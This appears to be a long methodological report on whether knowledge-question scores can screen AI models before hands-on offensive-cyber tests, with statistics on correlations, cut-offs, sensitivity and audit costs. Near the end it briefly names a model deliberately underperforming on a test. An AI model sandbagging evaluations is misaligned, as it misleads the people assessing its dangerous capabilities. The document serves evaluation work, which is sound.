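| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 79 | 43 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 81.4 | 30.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 84 | 39 |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 91 | 53 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 83.2 | Not reported |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 90.1 | Not reported |

Grok Code Fast 1 scored lowest and Grok 4.20 highest on both WMDP-Cyber and Cybench. Of the three models in between, Grok 4 had the lowest WMDP-Cyber score but the highest Cybench score. An assessor using a WMDP-Cyber cut-off of 80 per cent would have sent Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 on to hands-on testing and left out Grok 4.

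Chance could explain this reversal. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the 13-point gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast is about five tasks, and the gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 is fewer than two. The standard error on a Cybench score of about 40 per cent is nearly 8 points. Repeating the runs several times would show whether Grok 4 is really better. It might be, because xAI built Grok 4 Fast for speed and low cost, and a model built that way may keep most of its factual knowledge while losing some ability to work through a long task.

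The scores also don't all come from the same procedure. xAI tested Grok Code Fast 1 inside agent software because it expected access to tools, particularly search, to make the model more capable. The model's score of 62.1 per cent may therefore reflect help from tools, which a knowledge test is supposed to exclude. This doesn't affect the order here, since the model came last on both tests, but an assessor who used 62.1 per cent as a reference point for models tested without tools could set the wrong cut-off.

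Later cards break the series. In July 2026, xAI reported only the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP for Grok 4.5, and replaced Cybench with CyberGym, a hands-on test in which an agent has to reproduce crashes and build working exploits for known vulnerabilities. In August, xAI reported WMDP-Cyber again, but not Cybench. The card lists the WMDP-Cyber scores for both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 in its section on biology and chemistry.

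Grok 4.5's score is a problem for anyone who wants to use WMDP-Cyber as a screen. xAI described the model at release as its most intelligent yet, but it scored 83.2 per cent, about 8 points below the older Grok 4.20 and slightly below Grok 4.1. A WMDP-Cyber cut-off of 85 per cent would have excluded it, even though it scored 80.4 per cent on CyberGym in the July card, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.1. The 8-point drop is far too large to be sampling noise on about 2,000 questions, but a change in prompts or settings between April and August could account for part of it. Without a Cybench score for Grok 4.5, we can't tell whether it is better at hands-on tasks than Grok 4.20.

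From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, the WMDP-Cyber score rose by 6.9 points. The CyberGym score rose by 0.7 points, from 79.0 to 79.7 (the August card gives a slightly lower figure for Grok 4.5 than the July one). The score on CVE-Bench, in which agents exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications, rose by 4.6 points to 39.8 per cent. All three scores rose, but the gain in knowledge was a poor guide to the size of the gains in hands-on ability.

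### What the gap between the two kinds of score means

A knowledge test can work as a screen even if models score much higher on it than on hands-on tasks, as long as the two scores rise together. If every model's hands-on score were exactly a quarter of its knowledge score, the test would predict hands-on results perfectly. CTFKnow is the usual evidence that security knowledge doesn't carry over into security skill. GPT-4o scored 87.83 per cent on its questions but solved only 19.5 per cent of actual challenges. In 2024 this gap was a useful warning against reading a high knowledge score as a sign of danger, but it is a weak argument against screening.

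The gap between knowledge scores and hands-on results has also shrunk. GPT-5.6 Sol's best Cybench score in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues was about as high as GPT-4o's score on the CTFKnow questions. Models from 2024 with high knowledge scores failed at hands-on tasks, but assessors can no longer assume that newer models will.

CAIBench, a 2025 collection by Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, combines both kinds of test. It has more than 10,000 items across capture-the-flag tasks, contests in which agents attack and defend at once, cyber ranges, knowledge questions and privacy tasks. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) write in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* that CAIBench's results indicate that a model's security knowledge does not translate into an ability to attack or defend. As with CTFKnow, this finding needs caution, because strong models with high knowledge scores and mediocre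 task scores would produce it even if the two scores ranked the models identically. Since the collection includes both questions and tasks, it is easier for an assessor to run both on the same models under the same conditions.

Nobody appears to have published a correlation between scores on a security question set and hands-on results across a large and varied group of models. Assessors will mostly have to measure it themselves, and there are two ways they could get a misleadingly high correlation.

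### A wide range of models inflates the correlation

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means two scores rise together in a perfectly straight line. The correlation between WMDP-Cyber and Cybench scores is 0.85 across the five Grok models that have both, but −0.28 across the three middle models alone.

Three models are too few to make the second correlation reliable, but statisticians would expect the drop. When models range widely in ability, the correlation comes out high because tiny models fail both tests and frontier models do well on both. It can be high even if the scores are a poor guide to which of two similar models is better, and screening decisions mostly involve similar models close to the cut-off.

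If the relationship is a straight line with about the same scatter everywhere, a standard formula gives the correlation to expect within a narrower group:

```
r_narrow = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

r = correlation across all the models
u = spread of scores in the narrow group ÷ spread across all the models
```

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across every model an assessor has tested. If the knowledge scores of the models near the cut-off are spread a quarter as widely, so that *u* is 0.25, the expected correlation among those models is 0.46. The share of the variation in hands-on scores that the knowledge score accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, falls from 81 per cent to 21 per cent.

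An assessor should therefore calculate the correlation twice, once for all models and once for those within about ten points of the proposed cut-off. Only the second correlation has much bearing on the cut-off. But if the first is high, a model that scores 40 points below the cut-off is very unlikely to do well in hands-on tests, unless somebody has trained it for them.

Small samples make either figure unreliable. For five models and a correlation of 0.85, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.99, so xAI's figures are consistent with anything from a useless screen to a near-perfect one. Thirty models near the cut-off with a correlation of 0.46 would give an interval of about 0.12 to 0.70. That is still wide, but it is entirely above zero, which would at least show that the question scores help predict hands-on results.

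### General ability may explain the rest

The questions may also predict hands-on results only because both depend on general ability. A larger, better-trained model knows more about security, chemistry and history, and is also better at using tools. Scores on security questions would then correlate with hands-on scores, as would scores on almost any hard test.

One way to find out is to run a control, a test with no expected connection to hacking. xAI's cards provide one, since they also report scores on WMDP's chemistry and biology questions for the same five models. The chemistry scores, in the order of the table above, are 52.7, 83, 77.5, 84 and 90. Their correlation with Cybench is 0.89, slightly higher than that of the security questions. The correlation for biology is 0.88. The chemistry scores also rank nine of the ten possible pairs of models the same way as Cybench, compared with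 eight for WMDP-Cyber.

A partial correlation gives the same answer in one number. It measures how closely two scores go together after allowing for a third:

```
r_xy.z = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

x = WMDP-Cyber   y = Cybench   z = WMDP chemistry

r_xy = 0.851   r_xz = 0.967   r_yz = 0.886
r_xy.z ≈ −0.05
```

Once the chemistry score is known, the security score adds nothing to the prediction in this sample. The sample is only five models from one developer, so the result may not hold in general and could easily change with five more. But it illustrates the weakness of most evidence for knowledge tests, because a high correlation alone doesn't show that the security content of the questions contributes to the prediction.

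The security questions can still be useful. If hands-on ability in ordinary models simply follows general ability, any good general test will rank those models, and security questions are needed for the exceptions. A validation sample of ordinary releases contains no exceptions, so it can't show the value of the security questions. The sample has to include models trained on security material.

Developers and researchers have built many models fine-tuned for security. One example listed by He and colleagues is Cipher, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). After fine-tuning on 300 write-ups of challenges from Hack The Box, a training platform for human hackers, it matched Llama 3 70B, a model ten times its size. A general benchmark would probably score such a model close to others of its size. A knowledge test may reflect its security skill better,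 since write-ups contain a lot of security facts.

Other training could escape both kinds of test. Milner and colleagues describe CTF-Dojo, a project in which training on 486 records of successful attempts at security challenges improved agents' scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. Records like these teach an agent how to approach a task, such as which command to try after an error, and may add little that a multiple-choice question would detect. If models trained this way score low on the questions and high on the tasks, the screen has an important gap, and the assessor should send any model with such training straight to hands-on tests.

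### Running the check

In practice, the check comes down to a few steps.

1. Choose twenty to thirty models around the proposed cut-off, from several developers, and include models with low knowledge scores. Checkpoints of one model, or several models from one family, count for less than the same number of unrelated models. Add a few that have had security fine-tuning.
2. Run the questions and the hands-on tasks under the same conditions, with safeguards off and the same reasoning settings. Repeat the hands-on tasks at least three times, since they are the noisier test.
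3. Calculate the correlation for all models and again near the cut-off, with confidence intervals.
4. Add a control, such as chemistry questions or a general capability score, and calculate the partial correlation.
5. List the pairs of models whose order differs between the two tests and read the records of their hands-on runs. A model that refused half the tasks, or whose agent software kept crashing, says nothing about the questions.

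Three runs of Cybench on each of thirty models would probably cost under $3,000 in fees at the prices Kassianik and colleagues reported. Staff time would add to this, especially if the assessor has to run some of the models on its own hardware.

The check also goes out of date. A new generation of models can score higher on the questions for reasons unrelated to hacking, and Grok 4.5 may have scored lower for such reasons. Because models have changed so quickly, it seems sensible to repeat the check every time the assessor moves the cut-off, or at least once a year.

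### Hands-on scores have errors of their own

All of this assumes that the hands-on score is accurate. Milner and colleagues tested that assumption by looking at how agents obtained their flags. They ran six strong models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 240 challenges from four capture-the-flag sets, with a limit of $3 in model fees per attempt. The agents recovered 1,056 flags in about 1,400 attempts. Software then divided each attempt into steps, and two models from different companies looked for the point where the agent exploited the target and checked whether it came before the flag appeared.

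The share of recovered flags that followed from a demonstrated exploit ranged from 62 per cent on Cybench to 87 per cent on the set with the highest share. In many of the other cases, the agent read the flag from the target without a visible attack. Human experts re-judged a sample of 92 attempts without seeing the original labels, and agreed with 93.5 per cent of the "genuine" labels and 86.7 per cent of the labels for undemonstrated exploits. The labels are decent but not exact, and some agents may have exploited a system in ways that weren't obvious from the record of commands.

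Memorised flags were rare. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning. A manual check of these cases found that the model had worked out the flag in 115 and recalled it from training in only nine. Leakage is probably a bigger problem when agents can search the web. CTFusion, a study cited by Milner and colleagues, found that web search raised an agent's score from 12.59 to 24.07 per cent, and that several of the flags came from published solutions. It also found a success rate of 14.4 per cent on an older, reused set and 6.3 per cent on live competition challenges, although the live challenges may also have been harder.

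When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by a visible exploit, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 per cent. The models' ranking also changed. The rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.60 overall and 0.88 for Cybench. For the Hack The Box set it was −0.06, so the two scoring methods produced unrelated rankings there.

Cybench still looks fairly suitable for validating a question set. Its scores overstate how often agents break in, but correcting them leaves the models in much the same order, which is what a screen has to predict. An assessor who validated a question set on the Hack The Box challenges without checking the flags could reach almost any conclusion. The six models were all strong and probably close in ability, so any ranking of them is fragile. A wider range of models might have produced steadier results.

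Errors in the hands-on scores can make a knowledge test look more or less predictive than it is. Random noise lowers the measured correlation. If the true correlation is 0.9, and repeated runs correlate at 0.95 for the questions but only 0.7 for the hands-on tasks, the assessor will see a correlation of about 0.73, which is 0.9 × √(0.95 × 0.7). The measured correlation can also be too high if material from both tests has leaked into the model's training data. A model that has read many capture-the-flag write-ups will do well on questions drawn from them and may also remember how to solve the challenges, so the two scores rise together, which is not evidence that the model could attack an unfamiliar system.

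There is no quick way to clean up the scores. Milner and colleagues tried classifying flags by keywords in the command that first revealed them, but the method marked 28.2 per cent of the genuine recoveries and 29.0 per cent of the unsupported ones, which is no better than chance. Running `strings`, which lists the readable text in a program, can be a reasonable step in analysing the program or a way to stumble on an exposed flag, depending on what came before. For a validation sample of thirty models, it is probably enough for a model to judge the full records and a person to check the cases that affect the ranking.

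### Other cheap screens

Coding benchmarks are an alternative to security questions as a screen. Developers already run them on most of their models, so using the results requires no extra testing. Many recent ones also test the model as an agent that reads files, runs commands and fixes its own errors, which is much closer to a hands-on cyber test than answering multiple-choice questions.

xAI's August 2026 card allows a rough comparison. xAI lists CyberGym scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.6, Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the same five models appear in its results for three coding benchmarks and for GDPval-AA, a broad test of office work. Five models make ten pairs, and the table gives the number of pairs in which each test agrees with CyberGym about which model is stronger. There are two columns because xAI's CyberGym figure for GPT-5.5, which is not its own model, rose from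 73.7 per cent in the July card to 81.8 in the August one. For other companies' models, xAI took the scores from the developers' own documents where it could.

| Cheap test | What it measures | Pairs in agreement, GPT-5.5 at 81.8 | Pairs in agreement, GPT-5.5 at 73.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software engineering tasks | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | Code that a project's maintainers would accept | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
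| APEX-SWE | Integrating software and diagnosing failures | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office and professional work | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A random ordering would agree in five pairs on average. DeepSWE looks like an excellent screen and APEX-SWE a useless one with the August figure, but APEX-SWE does better with the July figure. The five models are all near the frontier and lie within about 6 points of each other on CyberGym in August, so changing one score can reorder them. This evidence is too weak to justify picking or rejecting a coding benchmark, which is why the check has to use many models and several runs.

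Coding ability also isn't the same as security ability. xAI trained Grok Code Fast 1 mainly on code, but it still had the lowest Cybench score of the five in 2025. This shows that specialising in code did not make up for the model's other weaknesses, but it doesn't show that coding benchmarks fail, because the model was also small and fast.

General capability indices average a model's results on many benchmarks, so they are less noisy than any single test. This makes them a natural control for the check described above. If an index predicts hands-on scores as well as the security questions do, an assessor can use it to rank ordinary models and keep the questions for fine-tuned ones.

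The strongest alternative to a question set is a short hands-on test. Tasks that an agent can finish in a few minutes measure the same kind of ability as the full test, so an assessor needs less evidence that their results predict the full test's. He and colleagues list one example, PentestEval, which splits a break-in into 346 smaller tasks by stage. Models averaged 0.41 on it and did worst at deciding what to do next, a skill that multiple-choice questions barely test.

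Short tasks also saturate. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF, one of the first sets of this kind, and the typical model in the study by Milner and colleagues recovered 79 per cent of the flags. Only 64 per cent of those recoveries followed from a demonstrated exploit, so the easy tasks partly measured whether the agent could find a flag without one. Scores on harder sets also rise quickly. When CyberGym came out in 2025, He and colleagues reported a best result of 17.9 per cent at one of its four difficulty levels. By July 2026 xAI was listing a model at 83.8 per cent, though perhaps not under identical conditions.

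Short tasks need a sandbox and working agent software, and a model can refuse them, as Claude Fable 5 did on Cybench. A developer that already has the software needs few extra resources to run them. Most assessors could sensibly run WMDP-Cyber and ten or fifteen Cybench tasks of medium difficulty on every model behind the frontier, and send a model on for further testing if it does well on either. Ten tasks are too few to rank models, because the standard error is about 16 points at a 50 per cent success rate. But a single success on a task that takes human teams several hours is informative about a model that scored low on the questions, whatever the correlation between the two tests.

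## Setting the cut-off score

A question set can rank models well and still make a poor screen if the assessor puts the cut-off in the wrong place. A high correlation with hands-on results doesn't show how many dangerous models, meaning those that have reached the capability threshold, score below a given cut-off. To choose a cut-off, the assessor also needs the screen's error rates, the share of dangerous models in the group and some idea of how much harm missing a dangerous model would cause.

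### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Doctors have the same problem when a cheap blood test decides who gets a biopsy, and their statistics carry over to models. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, set out the standard definitions. In terms of models, they are:

- **Sensitivity:** the share of dangerous models that score at or above the cut-off.
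- **Specificity:** the share of other models that score below the cut-off.
- **Negative predictive value:** the share of models below the cut-off that really are below the capability threshold.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how the screen sorts models whose real ability the assessor already knows. In practice, the assessor knows the score and has to guess the ability, so the negative predictive value matters most for a model that gets no hands-on test. It depends on the other two figures and on how common dangerous models are:

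```
negative predictive value = c(1 − p) / ( c(1 − p) + (1 − s)p )

p = share of dangerous models in the group
s = sensitivity
c = specificity
```

In this example, whose figures are all invented, an assessor has 40 models to sort and a screen with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 70 per cent. The table shows the results if 10 per cent of the models are dangerous and if half are. The results include fractions because they are averages over many such groups.

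| | 10% dangerous | 50% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 4 | 20 |
| Dangerous, sent on to hands-on tests | 3.6 | 18 |
| Not dangerous, sent on (false alarms) | 10.8 | 6 |
| Dangerous, left out (missed) | 0.4 | 2 |
| Not dangerous, left out | 25.2 | 14 |
| Negative predictive value | 98.4% | 87.5% |

In the first group, about 14 models go on to hands-on tests, and each of the other 26 has a 98.4 per cent chance of being safe. A model picked at random from the whole group would already have a 90 per cent chance, so the screen improves on chance by only 8.4 percentage points. The small risks across the 26 models also add up. If misses are independent, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one of the group's four dangerous models is among them.

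In the second group, the same questions and cut-off give a predictive value of 87.5 per cent, and the chance of at least one miss is 88 per cent. An assessor therefore can't assume that a predictive value found in one group of models will hold in another.

The assessor cannot read the predictive value directly off a validation sample. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* warns against this in medical studies that deliberately include extra patients with the disease. A good sample for validating a question set has the same feature, since it includes more strong and fine-tuned models than an assessor would normally see. It is better to take the sensitivity and specificity from the sample, estimate the prevalence *p* separately, and put all three into the formula.

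The estimate of *p* needs frequent updating. The best open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tests by months, so the share of dangerous models in a group of open-weight models could rise from almost zero to a large fraction within a year of the first closed model reaching the threshold.

### When screening is worth the risk

Let *A* be the cost of testing one model hands-on, *K* the cost of screening it, and *L* the loss from a missed model. Testing every model hands-on costs *A* per model. With a screen, each model costs *K*, a share *f* of them go on and cost *A* each, and a share *p*(1 − *s*) are dangerous and missed. Screening is cheaper when:

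```
K + f·A + p(1 − s)·L  <  A

which rearranges to

(1 − f)·A − K  >  p(1 − s)·L

f = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)
```

The left side of the rearranged rule is the saving on hands-on tests, and the right side is the expected loss from misses.

In the first group of the example, *f* is 0.36. If *K* is small enough to ignore, screening is worthwhile when 0.64*A* is more than 0.01*L*, which means *L* must be less than 64*A*. In the second group, where half the models are dangerous, *f* is 0.6 and the condition becomes 0.4*A* > 0.05*L*, so *L* must be less than 8*A*. These multiples are the number of hands-on tests saved for each miss, 25.6 ÷ 0.4 in the first group and 16 ÷ 2 in the second.

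The rule assumes that the hands-on test catches every dangerous model. If it catches only a share *h*, it would also have missed some of the dangerous models that the screen misses, and the right side shrinks to *h*·*p*(1 − *s*)·*L*. With *h* at 80 per cent, the first group's break-even point rises from 64*A* to 80*A*. Screening looks better in this case only because the hands-on test it replaces catches fewer dangerous models.

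Published run costs give some values for *A*. The Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues cost $42.47 in model fees for GPT-5.5 and $94.58 for Claude Opus 4.8. *SecProbe* (2026) budgets about $5,000 to run 353 security tasks once on each pairing of nine models with two kinds of agent software, or roughly $280 per pairing.

Longer attempts cost more. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt limited to 50 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AISI suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks with five attempts at each. At $10 an attempt, that suite would cost about $3,550 per model, although the $10 average comes from a different selection of tasks. The last row of the table is an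 invented staff cost for four specialists working two weeks at $1,000 a day each.

| Hands-on test | *A* | Break-even *L*, 10% dangerous | Break-even *L*, 50% dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench three times, GPT-5.5 | $42 | $2,700 | $340 |
| Cybench three times, Claude Opus 4.8 | $95 | $6,100 | $760 |
| SecProbe once, one kind of agent software | $280 | $18,000 | $2,200 |
| 71 AISI tasks, five long attempts each | $3,550 | $227,000 | $28,000 |
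| Four specialists for two weeks (invented) | $40,000 | $2,560,000 | $320,000 |

The conclusion from the first two rows is clear. Releasing a model that can automate attacks, without the safeguards its developer requires, would surely cost more than $6,100 on average, so nobody should use a knowledge test to decide whether to skip Cybench. *K* may not even be much less than $42 if the model reasons at length before each of 2,000 answers.

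The last row is harder to judge because it depends on *L*, the harm that safeguards would have prevented multiplied by the chance that it happens. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the harm is $100 billion, the low end of that range, an *L* of $2,560,000 corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 39,000 that a missed model causes that harm. Screening is worthwhile in the first group only if the chance is smaller than that.

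The chance may well be smaller for some models, because safeguards on a model prevent little if attackers can already download an equally capable one. The chance is larger for a model that is better than anything freely available, but such a model should go straight to hands-on tests. Few people would claim to know *L* to within a factor of ten, and the break-even points in the table differ by a factor of eight depending on *p* alone. The rule is therefore most useful for spotting the easy cases.

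Many assessors can't test every model, even if that is the best choice under the cost rule. If a team has the staff to test only 14 of the 40 models, picking 14 at random would find on average 1.4 of the four dangerous models in the first group, while the screen finds 3.6. The team should therefore use the screen even if *L* is 1,000 times *A*, and record the other 26 models as untested. The team can then use the cost rule to decide whether to hire more people.

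### Comparing cut-offs

A screen that passes the cost rule can still have the wrong cut-off. The next table compares three cut-offs for the first group. The middle row is the invented screen used earlier, and the error rates in the other two rows are also invented.

| Cut-off score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Models sent on | Models missed | Left out per miss | Cheapest if *L* is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
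| 65% | 95% | 50% | 21.8 | 0.2 | 91 | 37*A* and 91*A* |
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 14.4 | 0.4 | 64 | 10*A* and 37*A* |
| 85% | 75% | 85% | 8.4 | 1.0 | 32 | 3*A* and 10*A* |

Suppose a miss costs 50*A*. The middle cut-off then has an expected cost of 34.4*A*, made up of 14.4*A* for tests and 20*A* for misses. Testing every model costs 40*A*, and the low cut-off costs less than either, at 31.8*A*. Raising the cut-off from 65 to 75 saves 7.4 tests and adds 0.2 misses, or 37 tests saved per extra miss, which is too few if a miss costs as much as 50 tests. The assessor should raise the cut-off only while the tests saved per extra miss would cost more than the miss.

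Monaghan and colleagues take a real example from prostate screening, a study of 2,162 men, 499 of whom had clinically significant cancer. The study compared several cut-offs on a blood test that adjusts for prostate size. At a cut-off of 0.08, the sensitivity was 98 per cent and the specificity 16 per cent. The test would have spared 273 men a biopsy, ten of whom had cancer. At 0.15, the sensitivity fell to 72 per cent and the specificity rose to 57 per cent. At these rates, roughly 800 more men would have avoided a biopsy and roughly 130 more cancers would have been missed, which is only about six biopsies avoided for each additional missed cancer.

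The researchers chose 0.08 because they wanted a negative predictive value of 95 per cent. An assessor could set the same kind of target for models, but it would be too lenient for groups with few dangerous models. All three cut-offs in the table reach 95 per cent in the first group, including the one that misses a quarter of the dangerous models, but none does when half the models are dangerous. A target for sensitivity, such as missing no more than one dangerous model in 20, stays just as strict when dangerous models are rare.

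Developers have mostly described this trade-off without numbers. OpenAI wants evaluations that give "high precision and high recall" but sets no figure for either. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of models above the cut-off that are dangerous, which is only 25 per cent in the first group. Moving the cut-off usually raises one and lowers the other, so getting both requires a better test. In a screen, recall matters more than precision, because the hands-on tests will correct a false alarm.

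The Frontier Model Forum, which also prefers false alarms to misses, reports that many developers decide in advance what rise in scores, or how much time, will trigger a fuller assessment, however far the model seems to be from the threshold. Such a rule limits the damage from a badly placed cut-off. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are also cut-offs, but outsiders can't judge a threshold unless the developer publishes its sensitivity.

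### How little anyone can know about sensitivity

The calculations so far treat the sensitivity as known. To measure it, an assessor takes models that hands-on tests have already shown to be dangerous and counts how many score above the cut-off. Suppose there are five such models and all five do. The observed miss rate is zero, but a screen that misses 45 per cent of dangerous models would still catch five out of five about once in 20 tries. With no misses among *n* dangerous models, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is:

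```
upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Dangerous models tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

Medical researchers use this sort of bound when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/*n*. The rule is meant for samples above 30, and for five models it would give 60 per cent. The same guidance warns that seeing no side effects doesn't show that a treatment has none. If the test misses one dangerous model, the number of dangerous models the assessor needs to get the bound below 5 per cent rises to 93.

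If the miss rate in the example were 45 per cent, 1.8 of the 27 models below the cut-off in the first group would be dangerous, and the break-even point would be 15*A* instead of 64*A*. If half the models were dangerous, nine of the 23 below the cut-off would be, and the break-even point would be less than 3*A*. An assessor whose only evidence for the screen is five successes can't distinguish a 45 per cent miss rate from the one in the example.

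A model's score is much less uncertain than the cut-off's miss rate, with a standard error of about one percentage point on 2,000 questions. Doubling the number of questions would reduce that error but would not tighten the bound on the miss rate, which depends on the number of dangerous models in the sample. A report can therefore give a score to one decimal place while relying on a cut-off that has hardly been tested.

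Even the five successes may make the screen look better than it is, because the models that developers have publicly placed at a threshold tend to be flagships, which score high on nearly everything. The screen also has to catch less obvious cases, such as a smaller model with heavy security training. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity as a stable property of a medical test, though they note that it can vary in practice. Sensitivity is probably less stable when the test screens AI models, because their training changes every few months.

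Few assessors will find 59 unrelated dangerous models. They can get a larger sample by counting every model above a modest hands-on score, well below the capability threshold. If 30 models exceed that score and the screen catches them all, it probably misses no more than 10 per cent of models at that level. Models at the capability threshold should be easier to catch, unless they have unusual training. Assessors should choose the sample by hands-on results, not question scores, because any screen would look sensitive on a sample of models with high question scores.

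A hands-on test can also be wrong, so it is only a reference standard. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* prefers that term to "gold standard" because the test that decides who has a disease may be wrong too. GPT-5.6 Sol would have counted as harmless on its first Cybench result, although OpenAI rates it High. If such a model also scored low on the questions, the assessor would wrongly count that as a success for the screen.

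### Leaving a margin for better elicitation

A hands-on result also depends on how many tokens the assessor lets the model use. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still solving more tasks as they approached the limit. With more tokens, newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, so a low fixed limit may understate the abilities of new models more than those of old ones. However, the models were told whether each submitted flag was correct, which is more feedback than some tests allow.

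AISI found that models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, and that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. Raising the spending limit had a similar effect in the runs by Kassianik and colleagues. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 55.6 to 74.4 per cent on Cybench when it could spend more than $0.80 on a task, but GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points because it had already solved most of its tasks cheaply.

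An assessor who sets the cut-off using low-budget hands-on runs will label some dangerous models as safe. Attackers may also get more out of the same models later, with bigger budgets or better agent software. For both reasons, the assessor should apply a safety margin to the hands-on scores before using them to set the cut-off. Taking a few points off the cut-off by feel is easier, but nobody can say how much protection that gives.

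One way to do it is as follows.

1. Estimate how far hands-on scores could rise before the next assessment, using the gains from larger budgets and better agent software on earlier models. Suppose the answer is 15 points.
2. Lower the hands-on score that counts as dangerous by that amount. If 60 per cent on a task set was the warning level, use 45 per cent.
3. Relabel the models in the validation sample and work out the sensitivity again.
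4. Lower the cut-off on the questions until the sensitivity is acceptable for the larger group.

Suppose the 15-point margin brings in three more models in the first group of the example, and one of them scored below 75 on the questions. The assessor then leaves out 1.4 models of concern on average instead of 0.4. The negative predictive value drops from 98.4 to 94.5 per cent, and the break-even point from 64*A* to 18*A*.

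The question score can also rise with better elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues found that a much larger budget added 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, but 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard expert questions. Because the gain varies between question sets, an assessor should run the security questions with both short and long reasoning and use the better score.

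The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may leave a buffer for better techniques, give the results an expiry date, or do both. It suggests that for a modest upgrade, developers may be able to use earlier assessments to estimate the gain, but that a large jump in ability requires new experiments. An expiry date is safer when the assessor has little idea how big the buffer should be.

### Hands-on tests for models below the cut-off

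A developer that runs hands-on tests only on models that score above the cut-off will measure a sensitivity of 100 per cent, no matter how many capable models the screen misses. Medical statisticians call the milder form of this error verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that leaving unverified patients out of the calculation overstates sensitivity and understates specificity.

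Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how large the error can be. In their made-up cancer programme, 500 patients have a scan, and 100 of the scans are abnormal. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five have cancer. Counting only the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 per cent. Scaling the biopsy results up to all 500 patients, about 67 of those with abnormal scans and about 50 of those with normal scans must have cancer, so the real sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57 per cent.

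Hands-on tests on a random sample of low scorers allow the same correction for a screen, but the estimate depends heavily on a few cases. With four cancers among the 40 normal scans instead of five, the sensitivity would be 63 per cent; with one, it would be 87, and with none, 100. Cronin and Vickers give a real example, a study of cervical cancer testing that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 per cent. If one more woman had turned out to be a missed case, the figure would have been 70 per cent.

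Audits of models will be at least as noisy. If the assessor in the example audits five of the 26 low scorers in the first group, and the screen's real sensitivity is 55 per cent, the audit has only about a 29 per cent chance of finding a missed model. If half the models are dangerous, the chance is over 90 per cent. Audits can therefore reveal a screen that is failing badly, but an audit that finds no missed models is weak evidence that the screen works.

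Pooling audits over several rounds helps, but slowly. After 59 random audits of low scorers without finding a dangerous model, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of low scorers are dangerous. In the first group, 5 per cent of low scorers is 1.3 models. The screen catches 3.6 dangerous models, so its sensitivity could still be as low as 74 per cent. The pooled figure also assumes that the models and the screen have stayed much the same throughout.

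An assessor with working agent software can run Cybench on all 26 low scorers every time and use the random sample only for tests that need specialists.

Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off, where misses are most likely, makes better use of a small budget, but the assessor then has to weight the results. Suppose eight of the 26 low scorers are within ten points of the cut-off, and the assessor tests four of them and two of the other 18. Each dangerous model found in the first group represents two models, and each one found in the second represents nine. Without the weights, the assessor would badly underestimate how many of the lowest scorers are dangerous.

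Models in the audit sample also have to get the same testing effort as other models. Testers who believe a model is weak may give up on it sooner, so it helps if they don't know its question score. The draw should be random and come after the scores are in, so that nobody can leave out an inconvenient model.

Some low-scoring models should get a hands-on test even if they aren't drawn in the random sample. The Frontier Model Forum says that an unexpectedly low score may mean the test set-up is faulty or the model is deliberately underperforming. Grok 4.5, which scored 8 points below an older model on WMDP-Cyber, would be one such case. The assessor should keep these targeted tests out of the random sample, because including them would distort the estimated miss rate.

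### Revising and retiring the cut-off

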